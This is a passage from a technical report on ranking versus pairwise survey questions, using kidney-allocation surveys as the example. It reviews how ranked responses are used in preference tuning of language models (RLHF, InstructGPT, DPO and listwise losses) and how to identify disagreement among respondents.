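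Extra rankings can even make the error bars misleading if they are concentrated in a small group of alternatives. Han and Xu simulated 300 alternatives, 30 of them in a small group, and added more and more rankings within that group. As they did, the 95% intervals for the group's members missed the true scores more often. The added rankings narrowed the intervals but provided little information about how the group compared with the other alternatives.

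When the score is a weighted sum of features, the survey needs to vary the differences between patients. Rankings of patients A, B and C alone could never separate the weight on age from the weight on dependants, because B is 15 years older than A and has one dependant fewer, and C differs from B in the same way. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new questions as the answers come in, to compare alternatives whose differences the earlier questions covered poorly.

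They also show that poor coverage is risky when a model is used to pick the best option, because an option that rarely appeared in the data can get a high score by chance. In one of their examples, with four options, the option with the highest fitted score falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however large the sample. They propose lowering each option's score in proportion to its uncertainty. That may be sensible for a chatbot's replies, but in a kidney programme it would penalise patients for being unlike the ones in the survey.

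### When the ranking decides which pairs we see

Random sets avoid another bias. Suppose each member of a hospital committee ranks three patients privately, and the minutes record only each member's top two, in order. If patients A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B by 40 to 24 in the minutes, A beats C by 20 to 10, and B beats C by 6 to 5. B's lead over C almost disappears because B and C take the top two places only when a member ranks A last, which is unusual.

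Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, call this rank-dependent coarsening. In their model, which places are recorded doesn't depend on which alternatives fill them. They proved that under the Plackett-Luce model the bias can shrink or enlarge a majority but not reverse it, as in the committee's records. Copeland's rule, which counts how many others each alternative beats by a majority, therefore finds the right order with enough data. Their simulations suggest that the Bradley-Terry model does too, but they didn't prove it.

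The order may be enough to decide who gets a kidney, but estimating how many years of waiting make up for one dependant requires knowing the sizes of the majorities.

The protection also depends on the model. Suppose 80% of people rank the patients A, B, C, while 10% rank them B, C, A and 10% rank them C, B, A. If the survey records only the second and third places, A appears only when ranked last, so A would lose every recorded comparison even though 80% of people rank A first.

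Taking pairs from fixed positions also does some damage with real rankings. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues took one pair from each of the 5,000 sushi rankings and compared the resulting order with the order they got from all the pairs. Randomly chosen pairs gave a closer match than pairs from fixed positions. A survey can avoid this problem by choosing which patients to show before anyone ranks them.

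### Is a longer question worth the time?

A ranking of ten patients settles 45 pairs, but it isn't worth 45 separate answers. If the patients are equally good and people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, a ranking of k patients gives as much information about their scores as this many pair questions on random pairs from the same set:

2 × (k − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/k)

| Patients in the ranking | Pairs it settles | Pair questions it is worth | Comparisons needed to sort them |
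|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | up to 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | up to 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | up to 22 |

The last column assumes that the respondent sorts the patients as efficiently as possible. Whether a ranking saves time depends on what takes people longest. If it is reading the descriptions, rankings are much faster, since ranking ten patients means reading ten descriptions, while 14 pair questions require 28. If it is weighing one patient against another, a ranking of ten could take 22 hard decisions to give as much information as 14 pair questions. The two methods are closer for a ranking of three. Noisier answers in the lower places would make all the rankings less informative.

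On the same assumptions, picking only the best of k patients gives as much information as 2 × (k − 1)/k pair questions. That is about 1.3 questions for three patients and 1.8 for ten, and always less than two. Unless one patient stands out, there is little point in showing someone ten patients and recording only the favourite.

*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies the narrower task of finding the single best alternative with as few questions as possible. Its algorithm finds a strong candidate, tests the others against it in groups, drops those that clearly lose, and repeats. If respondents rank the top m of each group instead of naming only the winner, the number of questions falls by a factor of about m. Larger groups help a lot when one alternative is far ahead of the rest, but hardly at all when the alternatives are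 nearly equal.

All these results count the questions asked and leave out how long people take to answer them. Zhu and colleagues mention advice to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, but that limit concerns how many options people can manage. For kidney allocation, a pilot survey could show which format is more efficient by timing both. By the table's figures, ranking three patients is worthwhile if it takes less than 2.3 times as long as choosing between two.

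## 2017 to 2026: ranked responses in the training of language models

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which doesn't by itself make its answers helpful or safe. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgments of its answers. A labeller reads a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and judges several responses from the model, which are the alternatives.

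The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with labellers comparing responses. The developers then use those comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, and tune the language model to write responses with high scores. Christiano and others applied the method to simulated environments in 2017. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

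A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training examples, so the tuning includes a penalty for straying too far. It maximises the average of

reward − β × ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the tuned model writes the response, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Labellers in the GPT-2 study saw four responses and picked the best. The loss was minus the logarithm of Luce's probability for that choice, so the reward model was a conditional logit whose scores came from a neural network. Ziegler and colleagues offered four options so that labellers could read a prompt once and judge four responses. Early on, the researchers had asked for absolute marks, but people struggled to give consistent ones. With 5,000 choices, they tuned GPT-2 to write more descriptive text, and people preferred the tuned model's text to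 the original's 86% of the time.

When the researchers made these four-way choices themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time; random guessing would give 25%. In a later OpenAI project, researchers comparing two summaries agreed 73% of the time. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, these rates are 0.47 and 0.46, so choosing from four was about as consistent as choosing from two, although the texts were different. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers less often on the four-way choices, 38% of the time for positive-sounding text and 46% for summaries.

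### InstructGPT's rankings

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt instead of choosing a single favourite (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI used longer lists to collect comparisons faster, and trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts. By the formulas in the previous section, ranking four equally good responses gives as much information as 3.8 pair questions, whereas picking the best of the four gives as much as 1.5.

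The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When they shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted the training answers too closely and predicted new ones badly. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data can adjust the network to the same response eight times.

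They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and training uses those scores for all 36 pairs to adjust the model once. This took much less computing, and the model predicted held-out comparisons much better.

The loss is RankNet's, averaged over the pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. If the responses are equally good, however, a ranking of nine carries about as much information as 12 separate pairwise comparisons, while a ranking of four carries about as much as 4. Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting the whole ranking would also use the data more efficiently than splitting it into pairs.

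These rankings record the stated preferences of contract labellers following OpenAI's instructions. The labellers hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

### Tuning on a ranking without a reward model

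Rafailov and others introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The original version uses pairs, but the derivation also works for rankings of any length.

It starts from the quantity that the tuning maximises. Among all possible ways to assign probabilities to responses, the best is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

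where r(y) is the reward of response y. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible responses to calculate it.

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β × ln Z

The Plackett-Luce weight of a response is the exponential of its reward, which is Z^β × (p(y)/p₀(y))^β. Writing g(y) for the second factor, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

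Z^β g(A) / (Z^β g(A) + Z^β g(B) + Z^β g(C)) × Z^β g(B) / (Z^β g(B) + Z^β g(C))

Every term contains Z^β, so it cancels from both fractions, for the same reason that adding ten points to every patient's score was harmless. This leaves the Plackett-Luce formula with g as the weights, and the loss is its negative logarithm. This loss is ListMLE with scores computed from the language model's probabilities. With two responses, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

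Suppose β is 0.5, and tuning has made A 16 times as likely as before, made B 4 times as likely, and left C's probability unchanged. The weights are 4, 2 and 1, so the loss for the ranking A, B, C is 0.97, as it was for ListMLE.

Z cancels only because all three responses answer the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would leave two different Zs in the formula, and scoring a single response out of ten would leave one. A reward model can learn from both kinds of judgment.

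The cancellation also means that the loss depends only on how the responses' probabilities change relative to one another. If tuning left A as likely as before but made B four times less likely and C 16 times less likely, the loss would still be 0.97. A language model can therefore fit the rankings without becoming more likely to write the good response. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, add a small amount of ordinary next-word training to their losses to stop the model's output from deteriorating.

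### Other losses for ranked responses

Several methods train on whole lists of responses. RRHF (2023) penalises a model for assigning a lower-ranked response a higher probability than a higher-ranked one. PRO (preference ranking optimisation) applies the successive choices of the Plackett-Luce model to the language model's probabilities. LiPO treats tuning as a learning-to-rank problem and, like LambdaRank, gives more weight to the swaps that matter most. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Luce's rule for a single choice to compare one good response with several unranked bad ones.

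Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, put such methods into one framework, in which any model of choice that depends only on the rewards can supply the loss. Besides Plackett-Luce, they tried a version of the Mallows model with a simple formula, in which the probability of picking a response is proportional to φ^d. Here φ is between 0 and 1, and d is the number of responses on offer that rank above it in the central order. If φ is 1/2 and the central order is A, B, C, the probabilities of picking them are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as for Plackett-Luce with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If only A and C are on offer, A is picked two times in three under this model and four times in five under Plackett-Luce, because this model uses only the order of A and C, not the distance between them.

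Tang and Feng smooth this model's abrupt steps to make it trainable, which changes how the loss responds to mistakes. Suppose the language model scores the worse of two responses 3 points higher than the better one. DPO applies a correction of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. The Mallows loss, before an adjustment for the prompt, applies only 0.05, and its correction would be largest (0.25) if the scores were equal. Wrong labels therefore do little damage, but the loss also does little to fix the language model's serious mistakes when the labels are correct.

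Tang and Feng tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 64,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, rather than a person, ranked them. For the methods that learn from pairs, they kept only the best and worst responses. They tested the tuned models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems.

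| Loss | Data kept from each five responses | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 25.9% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | not tested |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two, in order | 47.7% | 40.1% | 24.9% |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 27.4% |
| Mallows | Top two, in order | 53.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |

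The Mallows loss with the top two had a win rate 12.8 points higher than DPO's. Replacing DPO with the Mallows loss on the same pairs produced 8.5 points of that gain, about two thirds, so that part came from the loss rather than the lists. Most of the gain disappeared after the adjustment for length, which suggests that the judge favored longer answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, lists brought no improvement. Results for other models were mixed. After the adjustment for length, the Mallows loss with the top two beat DPO by 6.3 points on Mistral-7B but lost to it by 2.4 points on Gemma-2-9B.

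Splitting the top two into pairs did worst, even though it preserves more of the ranking than keeping only the best and worst. This seems to contradict the previous section, where splitting lost only about a tenth of the data. Overfitting may explain the difference. Training on all the pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO, which suggests that each pair was a separate example. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained that way.

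Ranking more than the top two of five responses didn't improve results with the Mallows loss. It won 53.0% of comparisons when the top two were ranked, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four, and these differences are well within the margin of error.

Rankings can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that prepares for them:

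loss = (1 − ρ) × (loss for the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst possible ranking)

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the order to which the language model currently gives the highest probability, so it can be found by sorting the responses by score. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the reverse order C, B, A has a probability of 1/21 and a loss of 3.04. If ρ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 3.04 = 1.17. The second term grows as the scores move apart, which discourages extreme confidence. For two responses, this is equivalent to training RankNet with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 once the model scores the preferred response higher.

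Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback's own rankings of four responses, which come from an AI judge. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With clean labels, a ρ of 0.05 lowered the τ of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.362 to 0.347. They then corrupted every training ranking by moving a lower-ranked response into first place. Plain Plackett-Luce fell to 0.103 and the robust version to 0.146, while DPO reached 0.039.

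Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, a paper from October 2026, moved away from models of choice. Their loss increases the difference between two mixtures of responses, one drawn mostly from the top of the rankings and the other mostly from the bottom. For three responses, one version of it is half of

−(6/9) σ(A) − (1/9) σ(B) + (7/9) σ(C)

where σ turns each response's score, β × ln(p/p₀), into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes A much more likely and B slightly more likely, and it makes C less likely. The formula doesn't give the probability that anyone would produce the ranking A, B, C, so a survey researcher couldn't use it to describe how people choose.

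This loss did well as a training method. Haldar and colleagues tuned four models on five-way rankings from a reward model and had an AI judge compare each tuned model with its untuned version. Models tuned with this loss won between 55% and 95% of comparisons, compared with 51% to 83% for the Mallows loss and 49% to 69% for Plackett-Luce. The researchers kept only prompts on which the reward model's neighbouring scores were well separated, which removed the close calls that make real rankings difficult.

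### Lists against pairs

Some of these gains come from new losses that would also work on pairs. We can see what the lists themselves contribute by comparing DPO with its Plackett-Luce version, since the two use the same model of choice.

| Test | Measure | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng, 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval wins | 40.2% | 47.7% |
| The same, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval wins | 41.2% | 40.1% |
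| Wu and colleagues, 0.6 billion, ready-made responses | Kendall's τ | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| The same, 8 billion | Kendall's τ | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Wu and colleagues, 0.6 billion, model's own responses | Wins with GPT-4 as judge | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| The same, 8 billion | Wins with GPT-4 as judge | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Haldar and colleagues, 0.5 billion | Rank correlation | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Blume and colleagues, 1 billion, video captions | Relevance out of ten | 7.29 | 7.38 |

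Lists have a slight but inconsistent advantage overall. In the tests where the model wrote its own responses, lists of four did slightly worse than pairs despite using twice as many responses. The robust loss improved results for both formats. With that loss and the best ρ for each format, lists beat pairs by about one point on the 8-billion-parameter model and by less on the smaller one.

These comparisons also control for different things. Haldar and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps, but each step with a list uses more responses. Tang and Feng come closer to equalizing labelling effort, because every method began with the same five scored responses. Their "pair" is the best and worst of those five, as in best-worst scaling, so a labeller would have to judge all five responses rather than only two to produce it.

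Keeping only the best and worst responses also exaggerates the differences between them. If people rank A, B and C according to weights of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first and C last in 40 of 105 rankings, and the reverse happens in 5. In the pairs that are kept, A therefore beats C by eight to one, while the true odds are four to one.

None of the rankings in this table came from people. In most of the tests, a reward model or an AI judge ranked the responses. Blume and colleagues had a language model add one more error to a caption at each step, so they knew the right order in advance. They chose this method partly because people can't always rank captions. If a picture shows an empty table, for example, it's unclear whether "a bowl of fruit on a table" is a better caption than "a pitcher of water on a table".

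A reward model ranks responses by scoring each one, so ranking five responses takes five evaluations, however much of the order the developers keep. Unlike a person's judgments, its scores aren't affected by fatigue and can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Training on its rankings shows how efficiently a language model can copy a scoring function, but not whether a person's ranking of five responses is worth the effort.

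A ranking saves people more reading when the alternatives share a long prompt. Suppose the prompt is an article of 1,000 words and each summary has 100. Someone who ranks four summaries reads 1,400 words, and the ranking gives about as much information as answers to 3.8 pair questions, again assuming equally good summaries. If each pair question came with a new article, those questions would require about 4,600 words of reading. Kidney surveys have no long shared article, so the saving is smaller.

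But a reward model has to score responses to prompts it has never seen, so four pair questions about four articles might train it better than one ranking for a single article. The overfitting in InstructGPT suggests that many comparisons of the same few responses can't replace comparisons of new ones. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a second reward model on separate pair questions that took the same labelling time, so their results don't show whether the extra comparisons from a ranking outweigh the variety of separate pairs.

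Some human judgments of larger sets are publicly available. Ziegler and colleagues released some of their labellers' choices among four responses. SP-Rank contains both choices and rankings, and Community Alignment, from 2025, contains people's judgments of more than two responses at a time. Researchers can use such data to test different loss functions on human answers, but not to compare the costs of collecting lists and pairs.

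## 2016 to 2026: what three-way answers show about people who disagree

Suppose half of one large population ranks three patients A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second large population all six orders are equally common. If a survey asks each person about one pair, both populations split 50-50 on every pair, however many people respond. Asking each person one three-way question would distinguish the populations, because only the second includes people who rank B first.

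| Question | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | All six orders equally common |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| B or C? | 50% choose B | 50% choose B |
| A or C? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| Who is best of the three? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A, B and C a third each |

In the first population, patient B is everyone's second choice and a natural compromise. In the second, a third of people put B last. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three patients equal weights in both populations.

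The example is about heterogeneity, meaning real differences in preference between people. How much three-way answers reveal about these differences depends on how the researcher assumes people differ.

### Scores that rise and fall together

In the correlated probit model, each alternative's score is an average plus normally distributed noise, which can affect similar alternatives together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any such model of three or more alternatives, infinitely many others predict the same answers to every pair question. For example, if all the average scores are equal, the difference between two scores is as likely to be positive as negative, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations.

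First choices do depend on the correlations. Suppose the three patients have equal averages and equally large noise, and B's noise is independent of the others'. If the noise in A and C has a correlation of 0.8, B comes first 43% of the time, because A and C appeal to the same people and split their support, like the two buses. If the correlation is −0.8, B comes first only 27% of the time, because either A or C usually does well when the other does badly.

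A triangle shows how to work back from the answers to the correlations. Put a patient at each corner, and make each side as long as the standard deviation of the difference between those two patients' scores. If the averages are equal,

share who put B first = 1/2 − (angle at B) / 360°

If the three shares are equal, each angle is 60° and the sides are equal. If nobody puts B first, the angle at B is 180° and B lies on the line between A and C, as in the first population above. The angles fix the shape of the triangle. Its size doesn't matter, because doubling every score would change none of the choices.

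When the averages are unequal, the model has four unknowns (two gaps between averages and two for the shape of the triangle), but first choices supply only two independent numbers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore also use pair answers. The share of people with the order A, B, C equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as best of the three, so combining the two kinds of answer gives the frequency of every order. The pair answers show how large each gap in averages is relative to its noise, and the frequencies of the orders then give the triangle's angles. With more than three alternatives, a side shared by two triangles fixes their relative sizes.

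A survey can meet this requirement with full rankings of three, or with a mixture of pairwise and best-of-three questions. The number of rankings that guarantees a good estimate grows with the square of the number of alternatives and the inverse square of the permitted error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The researchers also proved that this growth is unavoidable, because every pair has to appear in enough questions.

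However, the guarantee doesn't help in planning a survey. The guaranteed sample size also depends on the probability of the rarest order of any three alternatives, raised to the power of −24, so halving that probability multiplies the sample size by about 17 million.

In the experiments, each model received one person's ranking of four alternatives and predicted the same person's choice between two others. The table shows accuracy for simulated people, where guessing would score 0.50. The logit follows Luce's rule and has no correlations.

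| Simulated population | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages, correlations of plus or minus one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Equal averages, random correlations | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Different averages, correlations of plus or minus one | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Different averages, random correlations | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The large gap in the first row comes from a population designed to make pairs fail. In the third row, pairs did just as well. When two alternatives have different average scores, the split between them depends partly on how much the difference in their scores varies, so pairs give some information about correlations but can't determine them.

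With real data on sushi, jokes and films, the probit trained on three-way choices beat the one trained on pairs by up to five points. But the logit usually did as well as the better probit, whose largest gain over the logit was two points (0.68 against 0.66), on the sushi rankings. Someone with only pair data could therefore avoid most of the loss by using the logit, which does not estimate correlations.

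Correlations mattered more for choosing a set. The logit's best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The probit trained on three-way choices gave a menu of one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion. This second menu included the favourite of more people in the test group. For a menu of one, all the models gave fatty tuna.

### People with opposite weights

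Another approach assumes that each person has their own weights for features such as age and dependants. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that having each person choose once between two options can't determine how those weights vary across a population, but having each person choose once among three can.

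Their counterexample has two equally common types of people with exactly opposite weights. For example, half the population could share the weights of the respondent from the start of the report, which gave A, B and C scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −3, while the other half has scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The population then splits 50-50 on every pair of patients, including pairs that nobody has seen yet. The fitted weights on age, dependants and waiting time are all zero, as if nobody cared about them. But when people pick the best of the three, 38% choose A, 21% choose B and 41% choose C.

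Pairs fail here because the Bradley-Terry curve is symmetrical. Two people with opposite weights cancel out, because one chooses A exactly as often as the other chooses B. Partial cancellation is just as hard to see. If 60% of people have one set of weights and 40% have the opposite, their pair answers look the same as if 20% had the first set and 80% tossed a coin.

The economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in a 2012 paper that choices from three options are enough. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the result, the features must vary continuously around zero, the options shown must be unrelated to people's weights, and extreme weights must be rare enough. The choices must also follow the logit. A kidney survey can't meet the first condition exactly, because the number of dependants is always a whole number. The result is still a good reason to vary the patients widely.

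To find the types in practice, the researchers adapted a standard method called expectation-maximisation (EM) to direct preference optimisation, which tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They choose a number of types and start with one copy of the language model for each. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each person belongs to each type, given the person's answers and the current models.
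2. Retrain each model on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and update the estimated size of each type.

With the two opposite types above, someone who picks A from the three patients has a 92% chance of belonging to the first type (0.69 divided by 0.69 + 0.06), so that answer counts mostly towards the first type's model and slightly towards the other's. The result can depend on the starting point, so the researchers begin with a rough grouping of the answers.

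They tested the method on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person chose once among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

| Type | Share of people | One model for everyone | EM, pairs | EM, choices from three | Types known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
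| Its opposite | 30% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Third | 40% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Choices from three helped with the opposite types, though the models still did far worse than they could have with known types and plenty of data. For the third type, a single model for everyone did best of the three methods that worked without labels. Part of the gain may come from the amount of data, since choosing among three equally good options gives about as much information as 1.3 pair questions.

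### How many options for how many types

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models also divides people into types, but gives each type its own weights for named alternatives instead of features. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that k types are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. Even full rankings of three patients are therefore not enough for two types. Their construction yields examples like this one:

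| | Type | Share of people | Weights of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Against A | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
| | For A | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |
| Population 2 | Slightly for A | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| | Strongly for A | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and last in 19%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible orders is as common in one population as in the other. But a fifth of the first population opposes A, and nobody in the second does. The rankings therefore can't support a report that a minority opposes A.

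Four alternatives are enough to identify two types. For larger numbers of types, Zhao and colleagues proved a weaker result, that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce an exception. This result covers two types with six alternatives, six types with eight and 24 types with ten. An earlier study of an Irish election had found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Neither result covers that case, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

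These results don't contradict the theorem by Fox and others, which assumes many different sets of three, linked by features so that each set adds evidence about the same weights. A mixture over three named patients can be estimated only from those six frequencies.

Combining different kinds of short answer can also replace a long ranking. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that two types of people are identifiable if some respondents name their top two in order and others compare pairs. The two types are also identifiable from a combination of first choices from sets of two, three and four, so no respondent has to rank anything.

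In August 2026, *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an example with four options in which three-way rankings cannot distinguish two populations. In one population, half the people rank the options A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If people rank only three of the options, the results are the same in both populations, whichever three are chosen. Only an answer that covers all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

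To get around this, the researchers lengthen the rankings without asking annotators to rank more responses. A language model writes extra responses, and the method places them all below the ones that annotators ranked. The researchers checked this placement with models trained on the original rankings, which scored over 81% of the extra responses below the existing ones. They also proved that the longer rankings make the types identifiable, but the proof assumes that any response can rank first. The extra responses never do in the data, so it's doubtful that the proof applies. Similarly, a kidney researcher would learn nothing new about respondents by adding imaginary patients to the bottom of everyone's list.

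MoPLEx nevertheless did well in tests. On UltraFeedback, where four responses are ranked by four criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, it matched 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion. The best method based on pairs matched 27.2%, barely better than guessing. The paper's headline improvement of 43.7% is the difference between these two figures. On a dataset with 12 demographic profiles, the figures were 57.1% and 19.6%.

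MoPLEx also predicted 75.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's rankings correctly. Without the extra responses, accuracy fell only to 70.7%, still above the 65.5% for a single model in place of the mixture. By the rule for named alternatives, rankings of four are too short for four types. The mixture probably helped anyway because its models score the content of responses, which links the answers to different prompts much as features link patients.

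Pairs can sometimes reveal types, too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of Bradley-Terry models to pairs drawn from 50 items. In simulations, they could recover up to four components but not five. This may have worked because opposite types cancel out, but randomly generated types are rarely exact opposites. They also fitted the model to people's answers about whom a runaway car should hit, and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orderings. Chawla and colleagues warn that a model this complex may not be identifiable, so the number is better evidence of real variety than of how many moral camps there are.

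### What one score makes of several opinions

Many projects need a single score for each alternative that applies to everyone. If people differ, that score can't be any particular person's true score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that, with enough data, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by Borda count. An alternative's Borda count here is the chance that a random person prefers it to another one drawn at random from the data.

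*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended this to direct preference optimisation. Relative to the original model, training most increases the probability of the responses with the highest Borda count. The researchers would rather maximise the average score across people, and they use an example with three equally common types of reader to show how this differs from maximising the Borda count.

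| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". In this example, though, the medium summary beats each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%.

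Averaging isn't obviously fairer either. These models measure each person's scores relative to the noise in their answers, so someone who answers consistently gets larger scores than someone who wavers. Averaging therefore gives the consistent person more influence, which seems hard to justify if the other person wavers because the choice between two patients is difficult.

A more serious problem with the Borda count is that it depends on which alternatives the researcher shows. In another of their examples, two equally common types of people score three responses. One type scores them 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response comes out best if the third makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but the first comes out best if the third makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. In a kidney survey, the number of elderly patients shown could likewise decide which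 of two young patients gets the higher score.

They found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which answer had the highest Borda count. The case is a little artificial, because nobody has to choose one answer for the whole country.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of a model. Pairwise data encode the share of answers that favour each alternative in each pair. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce those shares exactly only if the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

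A mixture of people usually breaks this rule. Suppose half the respondents have weights of 16, 4 and 1 for A, B and C, and the rest toss a coin. Then 65% prefer A to B and 65% prefer B to C. Multiplying the odds predicts that 78% prefer A to C, but only 72% do.

When the rule fails, the fitted model is the closest approximation, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. If a survey mostly asked about A and B and about B and C, the model would end up close to the wrong figure of 78%. If it mostly asked about A and B and about A and C, the model would get those pairs right but predict that 58% prefer B to C, instead of 65%. Developers can make the rule hold by drawing good and bad responses independently from two separate sources, as Pukdee and colleagues point out, but survey researchers have no such control over people's opinions.

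### Disagreement or indecision

A 50-50 split might not reflect disagreement. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider people who have no preference, or can't decide, but have to choose anyway. They assume that these people pick either option with equal probability, and prove that anonymous forced choices between two options then reveal only the average preference, so three very different populations can all split evenly.

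| What lies behind the even split | The same person answers twice | People may say "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and varies at random | Answers differ half the time | Nobody says it |
| Two camps with fixed views | Answers never differ | Nobody says it |
| Nobody can decide | Answers differ half the time | Everyone says it |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If 70% choose patient A, the share of undecided people could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. At the upper limit, 40% prefer A, and half of the undecided 60% happen to choose A.

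A survey can measure lasting disagreement by repeating a question. Saravanan and colleagues define lasting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, as twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. If two people disagree half the time and one person changes their answer 10% of the time, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. A survey can measure indecision directly by offering a "neither" option. It needs both methods to separate all three populations. The next sections describe surveys that have tried them on moral choices.

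The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers picking A, and picks A again to be consistent, will look more settled than they are. The data were all simulated, so they can't show how large this effect is.

Asking about three patients instead of two doesn't solve this problem. In the second population at the start of this section, all six orders are equally common. The three-way answers would be the same whether the population consisted of six groups with fixed, different views or of people with no views who ranked the patients at random.

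### Linking answers to people

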